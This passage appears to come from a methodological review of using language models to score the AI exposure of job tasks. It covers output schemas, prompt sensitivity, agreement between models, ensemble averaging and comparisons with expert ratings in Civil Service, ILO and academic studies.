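**Rejecting or rounding bad values.** Without constrained decoding, a model may return a value that is not on the list of allowed values. Rounding 0.73 to 0.7 changes the score very little, but even a small change can move a task across a cut-off. For example, a score of 0.66 is below the 2025 study's cut-off for high exposure, and rounding it to 0.7 puts the task in the high group. A score of 7 might mean 0.7 or might be a mistake, so it is safer to reject it and ask the model again.

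Readers can judge how much this matters if researchers publish how often it happened. The 2026 version of the Civil Service study reports refused and rounded scores separately for each model, but doesn't define "refused" alongside the counts. The word could mean that the model declined to answer or that the program rejected its answer. If the model declined, that might show that it avoids scoring certain kinds of work, such as policing or defence, while a rejected answer might only show that the model is bad at following a format.

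### Schemas in published studies

Published schemas differ mainly in whether they ask for reasoning and in how much the model does in one step:

| Study and step | Fields | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Ledingham and colleagues, 2025 | Task number, task text, score | Tool calling and validation |
| Wang and colleagues, extracting tasks | Advert's ID and title, skill groups; for each task, an ID, its text and its skill group | JSON requested in the prompt |
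| Wang and colleagues, scoring tasks | Advert's ID; for each task, an ID and an exposure class | JSON requested in the prompt |
| Mouchel and colleagues, with background material | Reasoning, whether the material was relevant, source numbers, exposure class | Constrained decoding |
| Mouchel and colleagues, without it | Reasoning, exposure class | Constrained decoding |

In 2025, Ledingham and colleagues had the model extract the tasks and score them in the same answer. Each score sat next to the text it described, so the two could not be mismatched as in the visa example. But because the model did both steps together, a change in the scoring instructions could also have changed the task list. The prompt asked only for the potential automation of each task "with GPT technology". It had no rubric and no field for reasoning, both of which the 2026 prompt added.

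Wang and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to extract between three and ten tasks from each advert, and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano to put each task in E0, E1 or E2. Using separate models lets researchers change the scoring prompt without changing the task list, but each label must carry the ID of the right task. The first model also links each task to a specialised or a common skill, and tasks with specialised skills count double in the advert's exposure score. An ID attached to the wrong task would therefore pair a label with the wrong weight as well as the wrong text. The scoring prompt requires GPT-5 nano to return every ID exactly once.

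The scoring prompt forbids explanations, so readers can't check the reasoning behind a label that looks odd. GPT-5 nano may still have reasoned before choosing the labels, because it can work through a problem before it writes its visible answer.

Mouchel and colleagues used their schema to prevent models from citing passages that did not exist. For each task, the models received up to five passages from news reports and research papers and had to cite the ones that supported their answer. The researchers set the highest permitted source number to the number of passages provided, though a model could still cite an irrelevant passage. The first field was named "reasoning (1 paragraph)" in the prompt's example but "reasoning" in the schema, and constrained decoding forced the models to use the schema's name.

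### Whether format constraints change the answers

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format restrictions make models reason less well. They gave models arithmetic problems and puzzles, such as joining the last letters of several words, and compared free-text answers with answers in JSON and similar formats. The restrictions lowered accuracy on these tasks, and stricter formats generally lowered it more. Results were more mixed for classification, in which the model chooses from a set of labels, and JSON sometimes improved accuracy.

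At least part of the harm came from field order. On the last-letter puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put its answer before its reason when it had to produce JSON, so it could not work through the problem first as it could in free text. A schema that put the reason first would have avoided this.

Kurt (2024) replied in *Say What You Mean* that the comparison was unfair because the free-text and structured prompts gave the models different information. He repeated three of the reasoning tests on a small open model, Llama 3 8B, with better-matched prompts, and constrained answers scored slightly higher on all three. Kurt worked for .txt, which develops constrained-decoding software, so he had an interest in the result. In *Generating Structured Outputs from Language Models*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) similarly found that constrained decoding raised accuracy on the same kinds of task by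 up to about 4 percentage points. Some of these researchers also develop such software, but the gains appeared with several competing programs.

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) helps explain the conflicting results. If a format permits only the final answer, the model has nowhere to write intermediate steps, and problems that need those steps become harder. The researchers let models reason freely and constrained only the parts of the answer that needed it. Accuracy on difficult logic and arithmetic problems was up to 10 percentage points higher than with the comparison methods, which included ordinary constrained decoding and unconstrained decoding.

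Tam and colleagues' warning therefore concerns formats that leave no room for reasoning or put it in the wrong place. It has less force against Mouchel and colleagues' schema, which begins with a paragraph of reasoning. It applies more to schemas that ask for only a number, such as the 2025 Civil Service schema, especially when the model does not reason before its visible answer.

The size of the effect on exposure scores is harder to estimate, because researchers could count mistakes in the tests by using problems with known answers, and exposure scores have no answer key. Researchers can still check whether a constraint changes the scores by rating the same tasks with and without it. They would also have to repeat one of the two runs unchanged, because a model's scores vary somewhat even when the prompt stays the same.

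### The Civil Service prompt experiment

Ledingham and colleagues used this kind of design in 2026 to test the content of their prompt. They took 5,623 tasks from 500 adverts and scored them with a baseline prompt. They then ran the identical prompt again, followed by nine altered versions. The rerun shows how much the distribution of scores moves by chance, and the researchers compared the effect of each alteration with it:

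| Change to the prompt | Shift in the distribution, relative to the rerun |
|---|---|
| None (identical rerun) | 1 |
| Removing the rubric | 9.5 |
| Removing the reasoning | 12 |
| Removing the numeric bands | 27 |

The numeric bands specify which scores go with which descriptions. Without them, two models, or the same model under two prompts, could agree that AI can do "some" of a task but score it 0.3 in one case and 0.5 in the other. This may be why removing the bands had the largest effect of the three. Removing the reasoning field also changed the scores, so the field does more than document them.

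The ratios compare each shift in the distribution with the shift caused by a rerun, so if the rerun hardly moved the distribution, a shift 27 times as large might still be modest on a scale from 0 to 1. They also describe all the scores together, not those of individual tasks. If one task rose from 0.3 to 0.7 and another fell from 0.7 to 0.3, the distribution would stay the same, so a rerun can look very stable even when many individual scores change.

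The experiment measures how sensitive the scores are to the prompt, not how accurate they are, because it does not show that the baseline scores are correct. Suppose the baseline gives a set of tasks an average of 0.5, and removing the reasoning lowers it to 0.4. The same 0.1 shift would make the scores better if a well-informed panel would have said 0.4, and worse if the panel would have said 0.6.

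The experiment shows that scores from the 2025 and 2026 versions of the study can't be compared as if they were measured the same way. The 2025 prompt had no bands, rubric or reasoning field, and each of these affects the scores. The scores could therefore differ between versions because of the prompt, even if AI had not improved.

Henseke and colleagues tested whether changes in wording alter the pattern of scores across tasks. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro four versions of their prompt: the main one, one with simpler wording, one with fewer worked examples, and one that did not mention the technology workers already use. The consistency ICC for a single rating was 0.845 across the four versions. Identical reruns gave 0.962 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.891 for GPT-4o. Changes in wording therefore seem to matter more than chance, but the comparison is imperfect because the prompt versions and the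 reruns were tested on different models.

Turning off random sampling did not make the ratings much more reproducible. GPT-4o's scores without sampling had an average rank agreement of 0.91 with its five ordinary runs, which agreed with each other at 0.90. Averaging the scores from the four versions of the prompt helped more, giving a reliability of 0.956, so a researcher with no strong reason to prefer one wording could use several.

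A consistency ICC ignores any constant gap between versions, so it can be high even when scores shift as much as they did in the Civil Service experiment. Mouchel and colleagues gave the same seven models a longer prompt, with background passages, survey data on working conditions and instructions to break each task into parts, and average scores fell. The models' average exposure score fell from 0.73 to 0.49 for occupations in the best-paid fifth of US employment, and from 0.13 to 0.06 for physical tasks. The additions mainly changed the level of the scores and did little to improve the ranking. All three were added at once, so it is unclear from this comparison which of them lowered the scores.

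Anyone tracking exposure over time therefore has to keep the whole prompt fixed, including the schema, or rescore the old tasks whenever it changes. Even a fixed prompt needs to be rerun occasionally, because scores can vary between runs. Henseke and colleagues cite Skills England, a government agency that used language models to build a national classification of skills. Repeated runs of the same prompts gave significantly different scores, and the agency had to revise its scoring procedure.

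## Whether different models give the same scores

Even with the same prompt, different models can give different exposure scores. In one comparison, the choice of model more than tripled the average score, while in another it changed the average by about 15%. The two comparisons used different models, rubrics and statistics. Job rankings usually differ less between models than the scores themselves do, so a study that reports correlations will look more reassuring than one that reports averages.

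### Three models and the 2023 rubric

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 label the same O*NET tasks with Eloundou and colleagues' rubric. According to Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's summary, the models agreed on the labels for 57% to 73% of tasks, and mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. Ledingham and colleagues cite a Cohen's kappa of only 0.36 between Gemini and Claude.

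The gap widens when researchers count the occupations above a cut-off. Northwestern University, Yin's employer, published an account of the study, *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, which also includes GPT-4, the original rater. One model rated 3% of occupations as high risk, and another rated 51% as high risk. Accountants scored as highly exposed under Claude 4.5 but much less so under Gemini 2.5, and the models' scores also differed for advertising managers and chief executives.

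*Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin's opinion piece for IZA World of Labor, gives the range from 14% to 51% as the share of occupations with high direct exposure. The figures are more likely to be averages, because the working paper's abstract reports a 3.6-fold difference in mean exposure, which is the ratio of 0.51 to 0.14.

Yin and her co-authors then used each model's scores to estimate how exposure was related to employment. For individual workers, the size of the estimate varied 2.4-fold across models. For counties, the estimate ranged from negative and statistically significant to positive and not significant. Yin writes in an opinion piece that one model predicted job losses and another predicted gains. That is too strong, because an insignificant positive estimate is compatible with no relationship. Still, the choice of model determined whether a researcher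 would have reported a negative effect.

### Similar order, different levels

Yin told Northwestern that the models' rankings of jobs "barely correlate with each other". But *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, a later paper by Ogut and Yin (2026), compared scores from GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 for 682 occupations under the same rubric. Pearson's correlation was between 0.88 and 0.93 for every pair of models.

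Correlations that high can coexist with frequent disagreement about labels. Suppose three occupations have ten tasks each, and a task is either exposed or not. The second model labels as exposed every task that the first one does, and some others as well:

| | Exposed tasks, first model | Exposed tasks, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation A | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Occupation B | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
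| Occupation C | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average exposure | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Occupations with at least half their tasks exposed | 0 | 2 |

The correlation between the two models' scores across the occupations is exactly 1, but the models give the same label to only 67% of tasks, and their averages differ by a factor of more than two. The second model has a lower threshold for labelling a task as exposed.

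A correlation of 0.88 also leaves room for large disagreements about particular jobs. On a common scale, an occupation's two scores typically differ by about half a standard deviation. That is enough to move an occupation such as accounting far up or down the ranking, even though the two rankings look similar overall.

### Eight models and the Civil Service

Ledingham and colleagues scored their 2.7 million Civil Service tasks with eight models from eight developers. The models could choose from eleven values between 0 and 1. These are the main results for agreement:

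| Statistic | Result |
|---|---|
| Weighted Cohen's kappa, average over pairs | 0.693 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, all eight models | 0.673 |
| ICC for a single model | 0.687 |
| Spearman's correlation, average over pairs | 0.756 |
| Lowest and highest model average | 0.274 and 0.438 |

The researchers conclude that the models rank tasks fairly consistently but agree only moderately on the scores themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 contributes a good deal to the disagreement, and alpha rises to 0.719 without it. Sonnet may be a stricter or more generous rater, but it also extracted the tasks from each advert and scored them in one step, while the other seven models received a finished list of tasks to score. Some of its disagreement could therefore come from this difference in procedure.

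The models differed most over administrative and clerical work. Of the tasks with the most disagreement, 82% came from Administrative Officer posts, a junior grade, and a disproportionate number came from the courts service. The models tended to split on these tasks, with about half scoring near zero and the rest scoring high.

For one photocopying task, the models' scores covered the full scale, from 0 to 1. Ledingham and colleagues read the models' justifications for such splits and found that they usually differed on whether the task needed a person or physical action. Photocopying could score 0 because someone has to carry the paper to the machine and load it. But the purpose of the task is to reproduce a document, and software can copy and send a digital document without paper, which would support a score of 1. The rubric can support either score, depending on whether handling the paper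 is part of the task's "substantive content" or just how the office happens to do it.

The disagreement over photocopying may not come from a misunderstanding of the task, so a more capable model would not necessarily resolve it. Adding a sentence to the rubric on how to score tasks that exist only because an office uses paper would probably help more.

### Which comparisons are fair

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found much closer agreement when they scored O*NET tasks for their index of how feasibly AI could learn each task by reinforcement learning. They used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Z.AI's GLM-5.3. The three studies measured different things:

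| | Yin and colleagues | Ledingham and colleagues | Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the models judged | Whether AI could halve the time | Share of content AI could perform | Whether AI could learn the task |
| Models compared | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Agreement on tasks, by pair | 57–73% same label | Spearman's correlation of 0.71–0.87 | Pearson's correlation of 0.868–0.898 |
| Lowest and highest model average | 0.14 and 0.51 | 0.274 and 0.438 | 29.2 and 33.6 out of 100 |
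| Highest average divided by lowest | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The agreement figures in the third row can't be ranked, because a percentage counts a near miss as a complete disagreement, while a correlation is unaffected by a constant gap between two sets of scores. The Civil Service kappa of 0.693 also can't be fairly compared with Yin and colleagues' 0.36. Unlike the ordinary kappa, it weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of 0.1 counts only a hundredth as much as a gap of 1.

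The last row is a fairer comparison because zero means no exposure, or no feasibility, on all three scales. The Civil Service study's averages were much closer together than Yin and colleagues', even though it used more models and so was more likely to include an unusually strict or generous one. Its numeric bands may have helped. The 2023 classes require more judgement from the rater, and a slightly more optimistic assumption about future software can change a score from 0 to 0.5. But the studies also used different models and tasks, so the comparison can't show that the rubric caused the difference.

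Much of the correlation between models' scores on the feasibility index comes from physical tasks, which automatically score zero. Each model gave a zero to between 42.8% and 43.9% of tasks, and pairs of models agreed on whether a task was physical about 94–95% of the time. If Gemini's and GPT's scores for the remaining tasks had been unrelated, their agreement about the zeros would still have produced a correlation of about 0.74. The actual correlation was 0.898, so the two models also agreed to some extent on non-physical tasks, but by less than that figure suggests. A fairer test would leave out the tasks that both models score at zero.

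The same caution applies to the models' high correlations across occupations under the 2023 rubric. Ogut and Yin built a measure from 232 O*NET attributes of each occupation, without using any AI scores. It is high for jobs that involve reading, writing and computers, and low for jobs that need strength and manual dexterity. Its rank agreement with the four models' combined score was 0.84. Much of the agreement between models could therefore come from separating desk jobs from manual ones, which is useful but does not show which of two desk jobs is more exposed.

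Averaging task scores into job scores also changes the correlations between models. For the feasibility index, the correlations rose from about 0.87–0.90 for tasks to 0.965–0.971 for occupations, because random differences between models partly cancel over twenty or so tasks. In the Civil Service, the correlation between two current models' scores for whole roles was only 0.68, below the average for individual tasks. This is probably because Civil Service roles are much more alike than occupations such as dishwasher and programmer. About 65% of the variation in exposure is between tasks in the same role, so averaging removes much of the real variation along with the noise.

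Agreement also depends on what the models are rating. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), fourteen models rated the work described in Chinese job adverts on several dimensions. The single-model intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.92 for manual skill and 0.81 for exposure to language models, but only 0.57 for human complementarity. Physical effort is easier to recognise in a job description than how AI might make a person more valuable.

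### Older models as raters

Exposure scores should rise as AI improves, at least when the rubric is about current systems. Ledingham and colleagues tested how much the age of the rating model mattered by rescoring 93,000 tasks from 10,000 vacancies with Llama 3 70B and Nova Lite, earlier versions of two models in their study. The older versions scored tasks about 0.1 lower on average than their successors.

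They also ranked roles differently:

| Models compared | Correlation between role scores |
|---|---|
| Older and newer Llama | 0.54 |
| Older and newer Nova | 0.36 |
| Two current models from different providers | 0.68 |

Switching to an older version therefore changed the ranking more than switching to another company's current model, although this finding is based on two older models and one pair of current ones.

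Ledingham and colleagues say that the lower scores are consistent with estimates rising as AI improves. The difference could reflect a real rise in capability if the newer models learned from text that describes more capable systems. But a new version may also understand the task better, interpret the rubric differently or have a different tendency to give high scores, and all of these changed at once.

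The altered ranking does not show which explanation is right either. A change in the rater could easily reorder the roles, but so could real progress, because AI improves faster at some kinds of work than at others. Noise could also be a cause. If an older model's scores vary more from run to run, they will correlate less with any other model's scores, even if its underlying judgement is the same. Rerunning the older models would show how much of the gap noise could explain.

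Researchers could separate the causes better by describing the technology in the prompt and changing one thing at a time. They could have old and new models rate the same described system, so that any difference in scores comes from the model doing the rating. They could also have one model rate two described systems. The difference would then come from the descriptions, provided that the model uses them rather than information about current AI from its training.

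The 2023 rubric only partly specifies which technology to assess. It refers to OpenAI's most powerful model, and a newer model doing the scoring could take that to mean a newer system, despite the rubric's 2,000-word limit. According to Northwestern University, Yin and her co-authors therefore warn against updating old scores by giving an old rubric to a new model. The three models they used all date from 2025, so age is unlikely to explain most of the gap between the models' scores.

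*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) comes closer to the second design. Three models scored exposure at four stages of AI capability, and each model's average rose from stage to stage. At any one stage the models ranked tasks similarly, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91. But GPT gave the highest average at the first stage and the lowest at the fourth, while Claude did the reverse, and the models disagreed most about how much AI agents added. Using the same model at every stage prevents a change of rater from looking like progress, but the estimate of progress still depends on which model is used. This matters for any study that relates changes in exposure to changes in employment.

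### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Ledingham and colleagues give three reasons for using an ensemble score. First, a single model may give unusually low or high scores. Second, a company may withdraw or alter a proprietary model, but six of their eight models have downloadable weights, so others can repeat the work. Third, agreement between models that differ in developer, size and age is more informative than agreement between near-copies.

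Averaging scores across eight models considerably reduces the effect of any one model that scores unusually low or high. A researcher who used only one of the eight could have reported an average from 0.274 to 0.438, a range of 0.164. Replacing the lowest-scoring model with a copy of the highest-scoring one would move the eight-model average by only about 0.02.

To see the limits, suppose each score consists of the correct score, an error that all the models share and an error of the model's own. If the models' own errors are independent and equally variable, the error in the average of k models has a variance of

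S + I ÷ k,

where S is the variance of the shared error and I is the variance of each model's own error. Suppose the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.10 and each model's own error has one of 0.16:

| Number of models | Typical error of the average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.10 |

Averaging the scores from eight models removes most of the error that averaging can remove. Using 100 models instead brings almost no further improvement because the error the models share stays at 0.10.

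Published reliability figures for ensembles account only for errors that differ from model to model. The Civil Service ICC of 0.687 for one model implies a reliability of about 0.95 for the average of eight. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, the average of fourteen models reached 0.95 to 0.99, depending on the dimension. These figures mean that another panel of similar models would produce nearly the same averages. If every model overestimates how well AI can handle a complaint from an angry customer, the second panel will overestimate it too, and the reliability will still be high.

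Different models can make the same errors for several reasons. Ogut and Yin mention shared training data, task descriptions and labelling conventions. All eight Civil Service models also worked from the same adverts, so none could account for duties that an advert left out. Yin and her co-authors call the whole approach circular because it uses the technology under study to measure its own reach.

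Ogut and Yin tested for shared errors by estimating a common factor behind the four models' scores and checking whether the remaining differences were correlated. Every correlation was below 0.1 in absolute value, which is evidence against an error shared by only two of the models. The test cannot rule out an error shared by all four, because that error would be included in the common factor.

Models from the same developer may give more similar scores. In *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026), three models scored 114 tasks for the thinking each task requires, rather than for exposure. Scores from two versions of Claude had a correlation of 0.77 with each other, but only 0.41 and 0.31 with scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The two Claude models may both be better raters, or they may make the same mistakes. The correlations are consistent with either explanation, so an ensemble with several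 models from one developer could look more reliable than it is.

Averaging can also hide important disagreement between models. If four models score photocopying at 0 and four score it at 1, the ensemble score is 0.5. Under the Civil Service rubric, this would mean that AI could do half the task, although none of the eight models gave that score. A task that all eight models scored at 0.5 would have the same ensemble score. Ledingham and colleagues calculate the spread of the models' scores as well as their average, and publishing both would let readers tell these cases apart.

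Even when different models give similar scores, the average can be wrong. Checking it requires evidence from outside the models, such as ratings by people who know the work.

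## Whether model scores agree with expert ratings

In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues compared GPT-4's exposure labels with human ones. Later accounts sometimes overstate the human raters' expertise. For example, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) write in *Generative AI and Jobs*, the working paper behind the ILO's current exposure index, that GPT-4 aligned closely with "a survey of 70 AI experts". According to the original paper, the raters were Eloundou and colleagues themselves, along with contracted annotators who had reviewed the output of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for OpenAI. The raters knew language models well but were unfamiliar with most of the jobs.

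### GPT-4 and its human annotators

The authors labelled the O*NET work activities that clearly called for physical effort or dexterity. The annotators labelled the other activities and some individual tasks, mainly those that had no linked activity or whose activity labels gave no clear answer. The remaining tasks took their human label from their activities. Annotators mostly did not know which occupations an activity belonged to, whereas GPT-4 was given each task together with its occupation. Some of the disagreement therefore arises because the human raters and GPT-4 judged different things.

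These are the results for the three ways of turning classes into numbers:

| Measure | Credit for E1 | Credit for E2 | Agreement | Pearson's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 1 | 0 | 80.8% | 0.223 |
| Beta | 1 | 0.5 | 65.6% | 0.591 |
| Zeta | 1 | 1 | 82.1% | 0.654 |

Human raters and GPT-4 agree on a similar percentage of tasks under alpha and zeta, but the correlations between their ratings are very different. Only about 15% of tasks count as exposed under alpha, so chance would produce about 75% agreement. Under zeta, the human raters labelled 47% of tasks as exposed and GPT-4 labelled 56%, so chance would produce only about 50% agreement.

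Given these averages, an agreement rate of 80.8% means that GPT-4 and the human raters both chose E1 for about 5% of all tasks. GPT-4 therefore chose E1 for only about a third of the tasks that the human raters considered directly exposed.

Beta has the lowest percentage agreement because it can take three values, and the percentage counts even near misses as complete disagreements. GPT-4 and the annotators broadly agreed on which tasks language models might eventually speed up, but not on which tasks a chatbot alone could already speed up. This comparison therefore gives little support to a study that counts only E1.

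Eloundou and colleagues adjusted the wording of GPT-4's rubric to bring its answers closer to a sample of their own labels, so even the better figures are not an independent test of the model. With a second version of the rubric, the correlation with the human labels was 0.538 for beta and 0.589 for zeta. Adjusting a prompt is a sensible way to get a model to follow a rubric, but it accounts for part of the resulting agreement. Measuring how much would require labels that were not used in the adjustment.

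The researchers also collected extra labels for tasks on which the two sides strongly disagreed. Relabelling only the disagreements tends to raise agreement, because nobody rechecks the labels that matched by chance.

Eloundou and colleagues did not study the disagreements rigorously, but they noticed three kinds of task that caused trouble:

- meetings and negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits before AI could help
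- decisions and counselling, where rules or custom call for human judgement or empathy
- tasks such as making reservations, which existing software can already automate

In all three cases, a rater can know exactly what a language model can do and still be unsure which class to choose. A clearer rubric might settle such cases.

The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested an early version of GPT-4 and the rubric covered systems like those then in ChatGPT, which belonged to the older GPT-3.5 family. But GPT-4's labels are still in use. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions and AI exposure, uses GPT-4's beta scores as its main measure of exposure to language models and leaves out the human scores, although Eloundou and colleagues presented the human labels as their primary results.

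Scores from newer models can correlate very highly with the 2023 human labels, even when the models are scoring something different. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink had three models score whether AI could learn each task through reinforcement learning. Across occupations, the models' scores correlated at 0.854 to 0.890 with the human beta scores. Most of that agreement came from low scores for physical work, as their results without physical tasks showed. A high correlation with expert ratings may therefore mean little more than that both the models and the experts score manual jobs lower than desk jobs.

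### Fifteen specialists and eight models

Ledingham and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2026. They recruited 15 specialists who develop and evaluate AI tools for Civil Service work. Each specialist independently scored the same 71 tasks, which came from ten roles, using the rubric that the models had received. The researchers then compared the models' scores with the human consensus, the average of the 15 specialists' scores for each task:

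| Rater | Pearson's correlation | Bias | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight models | 0.894 | −0.039 | 0.081 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.874 | −0.171 | 0.171 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.868 | +0.029 | 0.081 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.813 | +0.048 | 0.099 |
| GLM-5 | 0.812 | −0.068 | 0.104 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.787 | −0.052 | 0.103 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.717 | −0.078 | 0.116 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.714 | +0.001 | 0.113 |
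| Nova 2 Lite | 0.676 | −0.020 | 0.119 |

The ensemble's scores correlated more strongly with the specialists' ratings than any single model's did, but Qwen had the same mean absolute error. An organisation that needed to score sensitive documents on its own computers could therefore have used Qwen, which has downloadable weights, and lost little accuracy by this measure. But Qwen's strong result was known only after the test, and a different model might do best on another 71 tasks.

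Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked the tasks slightly better than Qwen did, but its error was twice as large, so correlation alone is not enough to judge agreement with human ratings. Claude's mean absolute error equals the size of its bias, which means it scored nearly every task below the human average. Without Claude, the ensemble's bias would shrink by about half, from −0.039 to −0.020. Ministral had almost no bias because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, but its error was larger than the ensemble's.

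The test covers only the scoring, because the specialists worked from tasks that Claude had already extracted from the adverts. Human readers might have divided the work into different tasks. In a separate check of 200 job descriptions, the model extracted an average of 12 tasks from each, while a human reviewer extracted 8.

### How much the experts disagree

The 15 specialists often disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.361, and an individual's scores had an average correlation of 0.664 with the consensus. All eight models, even Nova 2 Lite, had a higher correlation with the consensus than that average. If the consensus included each specialist's own scores, as an average of all 15 would, the comparison was slightly biased in the specialists' favour.

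AI experts also disagreed in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), for which 52 researchers and engineers rated how well current AI could automate tasks, with at least two rating each task. Alpha was 0.539, which is higher than in the Civil Service test, but the review process may explain some of the difference. Further reviews kept the standard deviation of each task's ratings to no more than 1, which limited how far the experts could disagree. Alpha was 0.511 for ratings of how much human involvement a task would need.

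The Civil Service models had an alpha of 0.673 across all 2.7 million tasks, which means they agreed with each other more than the specialists did. The specialists' figure comes from a different set of tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Closer agreement also doesn't show that the models are more accurate, since they may share errors. Because experts often disagree with each other, a model's failure to match one of them is weak evidence against it.

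The ensemble averages eight sets of scores, which removes much of the noise, so comparing it with one specialist would also be unfair. Ledingham and colleagues therefore split the specialists at random into a group of eight and a group of seven, and repeated this 500 times. Each time, they compared the average scores of the eight specialists and of the eight models with the average scores of the other seven specialists. The mean correlation was 0.89 for the specialists and 0.87 for the models.

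This design is fair in that each side averages eight raters and neither side's scores form part of the target. The result means that replacing a second panel of eight specialists with the eight models would have only slightly reduced how closely the scores followed the first panel's order.

Neither side could have been expected to reach 1, because the average of seven people still contains some noise. Suppose the specialists are interchangeable, apart from independent errors, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The reliability of the average of k specialists is then

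R(k) = kρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

and the expected correlation between the two groups is the square root of R(8) × R(7). For this to equal 0.89, ρ must be about 0.52. That is higher than the alpha of 0.361, in part because a correlation ignores differences in how generous people are overall.

On these assumptions, even scores that perfectly matched the opinion of an unlimited number of similar specialists would correlate at only about 0.94 with the group of seven. A panel of five or six specialists would achieve the same 0.87 as the ensemble. So if an organisation could afford only two or three such reviewers, the ensemble's ranking of its tasks would probably be closer to a large panel's than the reviewers' ranking would be.

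### What the test leaves uncertain

The 500 splits reuse the same people and tasks, so they do not make the sample larger. If the 71 tasks were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.894 would run from about 0.83 to 0.93. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because about seven tasks came from each role and tasks in the same role share features. The correlation between the ten roles' average scores was 0.913, but with only ten roles the interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.98. A difference as small as the one between 0.87 and 0.89 could easily reverse in another sample.

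Ten roles may also include few of the tasks that are hardest to score. The eight models disagreed most about junior clerical work, especially in the courts, and expert opinion would be most useful there. A sample with many easy cases could produce a high correlation without resolving those disagreements. A future test could deliberately include tasks the models disagreed on and report those results separately.

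The specialists' knowledge also limits the test. They understood AI tools and presumably something of the work those tools support, but they may never have decided a visa application or searched a cell. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that high-quality labels require people who do the job or know its tasks in depth. For example, specialists and models could both underestimate how often a routine application is missing a document, and their shared mistake would count as agreement.

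Averaging the specialists' ratings and the models' scores can also make the two groups appear to agree on a score that few individual raters gave. If the specialists and the models were each evenly split on whether photocopying is exposed, both averages would be 0.5 and the test would record a perfect match. Comparing the spread of the two sets of scores would reveal such cases.

The ensemble's overall bias was small (−0.039), but the higher the average of the human and ensemble scores for a task, the further the ensemble fell below the specialists. Ledingham and colleagues report a correlation of −0.618 between that average and the difference. Together with the correlation of 0.894 between the ensemble's and specialists' scores, this implies that the ensemble's scores were only about 70% as spread out as the specialists' consensus.

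The ensemble's narrower spread makes highly exposed tasks look closer to average. It scored eight of the ten roles below the consensus, but Prison Officer 0.088 above it and Programme Manager 0.025 above it. Adding 0.039 to every score would remove the average bias but increase the error for those two roles. It would also leave the most exposed tasks with lower scores than the specialists gave them. Matching the specialists would require stretching the scale as well as shifting it, and 71 tasks are too few to do that precisely.

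GPT-4 showed a similar pattern in 2023. It gave occupations a higher average beta score than the human raters did (0.34 against 0.30), but tended to score the most exposed occupations lower than they did. Averaging may contribute to the narrow spread in the Civil Service test, because combining different models' scores pulls the result towards the middle when they disagree. It cannot fully explain both results, since GPT-4 was a single model.

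It is also unclear whether the ensemble or the specialists are wrong when they differ. No one had measured how much of each task current AI could do, so the consensus is only another estimate. People who build AI tools may overestimate them, in which case the ensemble's lower scores could be closer to the truth. But the specialists may also know of recent systems missing from the models' training data, which would make their higher scores more accurate.

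### The ILO's labour-market experts

The ILO chose a different kind of expert because it expected technologists to be too optimistic. Gmyrek and colleagues wanted people who understood occupations and how work happens in practice, and did not require expertise in designing AI. They cite earlier forecasts that machines would soon take over garment production. Those forecasts underestimated how hard it is for a machine to stitch fabric that bends and slips.

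The panel came from the ILO, Poland's Ministry of Family, Labour and Social Policy, and NASK, a Polish research institute. Its members reviewed 608 tasks that Polish workers had already scored in a survey. To choose them, the researchers grouped the surveyed tasks by occupation, survey score and similarity of meaning, and sampled from every group so that the experts' corrections could guide the scores of similar tasks.

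The experts often changed the survey scores considerably. They consistently lowered them in manual occupations, while in clerical and professional work they raised some and lowered others. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5, then read both human scores for each task and proposed a compromise, and the researchers averaged the two proposals. These are some of the largest revisions:

| Task | Survey | Experts | Final score |
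|---|---|---|---|
| Welding with various methods and machines | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Running a card game, including dealing and paying out | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Estimating a household budget | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Keeping records of classes with children | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The experts saw the average survey score before giving their own, and they could accept it by leaving it unchanged. That probably kept some of their scores closer to the survey average. Similarly, Colombo and colleagues' reviewers saw a model's score and its justification first. The Civil Service specialists scored the tasks independently, so their agreement with the models is more informative.

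The two arbitrating models' proposed scores had a correlation of 0.96 and differed by more than 0.2 for only three tasks. This does not show that either model would have agreed with the experts unaided, because both were given the same pair of human scores, and a sensible compromise would usually lie between them. To keep the models from automatically siding with the experts, the researchers described the workers as having practical knowledge of the work and the experts as having more theoretical knowledge.

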